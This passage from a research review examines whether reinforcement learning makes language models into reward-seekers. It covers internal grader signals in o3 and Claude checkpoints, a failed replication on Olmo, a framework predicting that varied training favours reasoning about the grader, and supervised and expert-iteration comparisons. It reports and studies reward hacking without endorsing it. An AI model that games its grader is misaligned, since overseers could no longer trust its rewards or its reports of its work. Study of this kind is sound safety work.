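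Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has internal signals that track how easily it could exploit an environment, and that these signals grew more distinct during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. What models write about their graders may be a less sensitive measure. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late o3 checkpoint mentioned the grader about equally often, in 30% to 32% of responses.

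The rise during training was observed in a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker. But the method needed a lot of adjustment to work, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the model had not absorbed the documents.

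### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking does grow during training, the range of tasks may be part of the reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do it.

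If a training run's 10,000 updates are split evenly among environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by at most 1,000 updates when there are 10 environments, and at most 10 when there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced by all 10,000 in both cases. Wrong answers that a verifier accepts on many queries can likewise be reinforced by many updates.

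A strategy still has to appear before it can spread, as Soubki and colleagues found for traits in general, but it may not need to be common. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Doing what the designers intended works as well as reward-seeking in every environment where the evaluator is right, so training on varied environments doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where observed and true reward differ. If they differ in 10 of 1,000 environments, a model earns more in those 10 by following the grader. If each of the 10 has a different flaw, a narrow trick helps in only one, while a model that reasons about its grader could benefit in all of them.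 Systematic errors could therefore together reward the general habit of reasoning about the grader, even when no single error is common, though nobody has shown this happening in a large training run.

Adding more environments can't remove reward-seeking if the evaluators in them judge correctly. A model that accurately predicts what an evaluator will reward earns full reward in those environments, so no update discourages reward-seeking.

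### Would copying have done the same?

None of these studies compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on matching data, so they can't show how much of the behaviour depends on the training method. Wen and colleagues' starting models had learned to imitate existing answers and programs, and people already approved 30% to 47% of their wrong responses. The later rise in that share came from training against a faulty reward. A fairer supervised comparison would have been to draw responses from each starting model, keep those the same reward approved, and train on them once.

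In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found similar results with a variant of expert iteration, in which a model is repeatedly trained to imitate its own most successful responses. Each round is supervised learning, but the updated model generates the examples for the next round. One round can increase the frequency of a harmful response by only a limited factor, but these factors multiply across rounds. Supervised updates therefore offer little protection when the model generates its own training data.

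Supervised training can also produce a model that follows its grader. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b on examples of a model pleasing the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy had learned to please. In one comparison between grader and users, the grader-pleasing copy had a gap of 81 points. But every example that copy trained on showed the behaviour, whereas nobody had deliberately put the behaviour into the o3 run. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such a small dataset teaches surface patterns more than deep preferences.

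A more direct test would be to fine-tune the early o3 checkpoint on responses from the late checkpoint and then measure the gap again. If the gap grew as much as it had during reinforcement learning, copying would be enough to pass on the tendency. Those responses would still come from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so a second test would need examples from people or from a model without that training.
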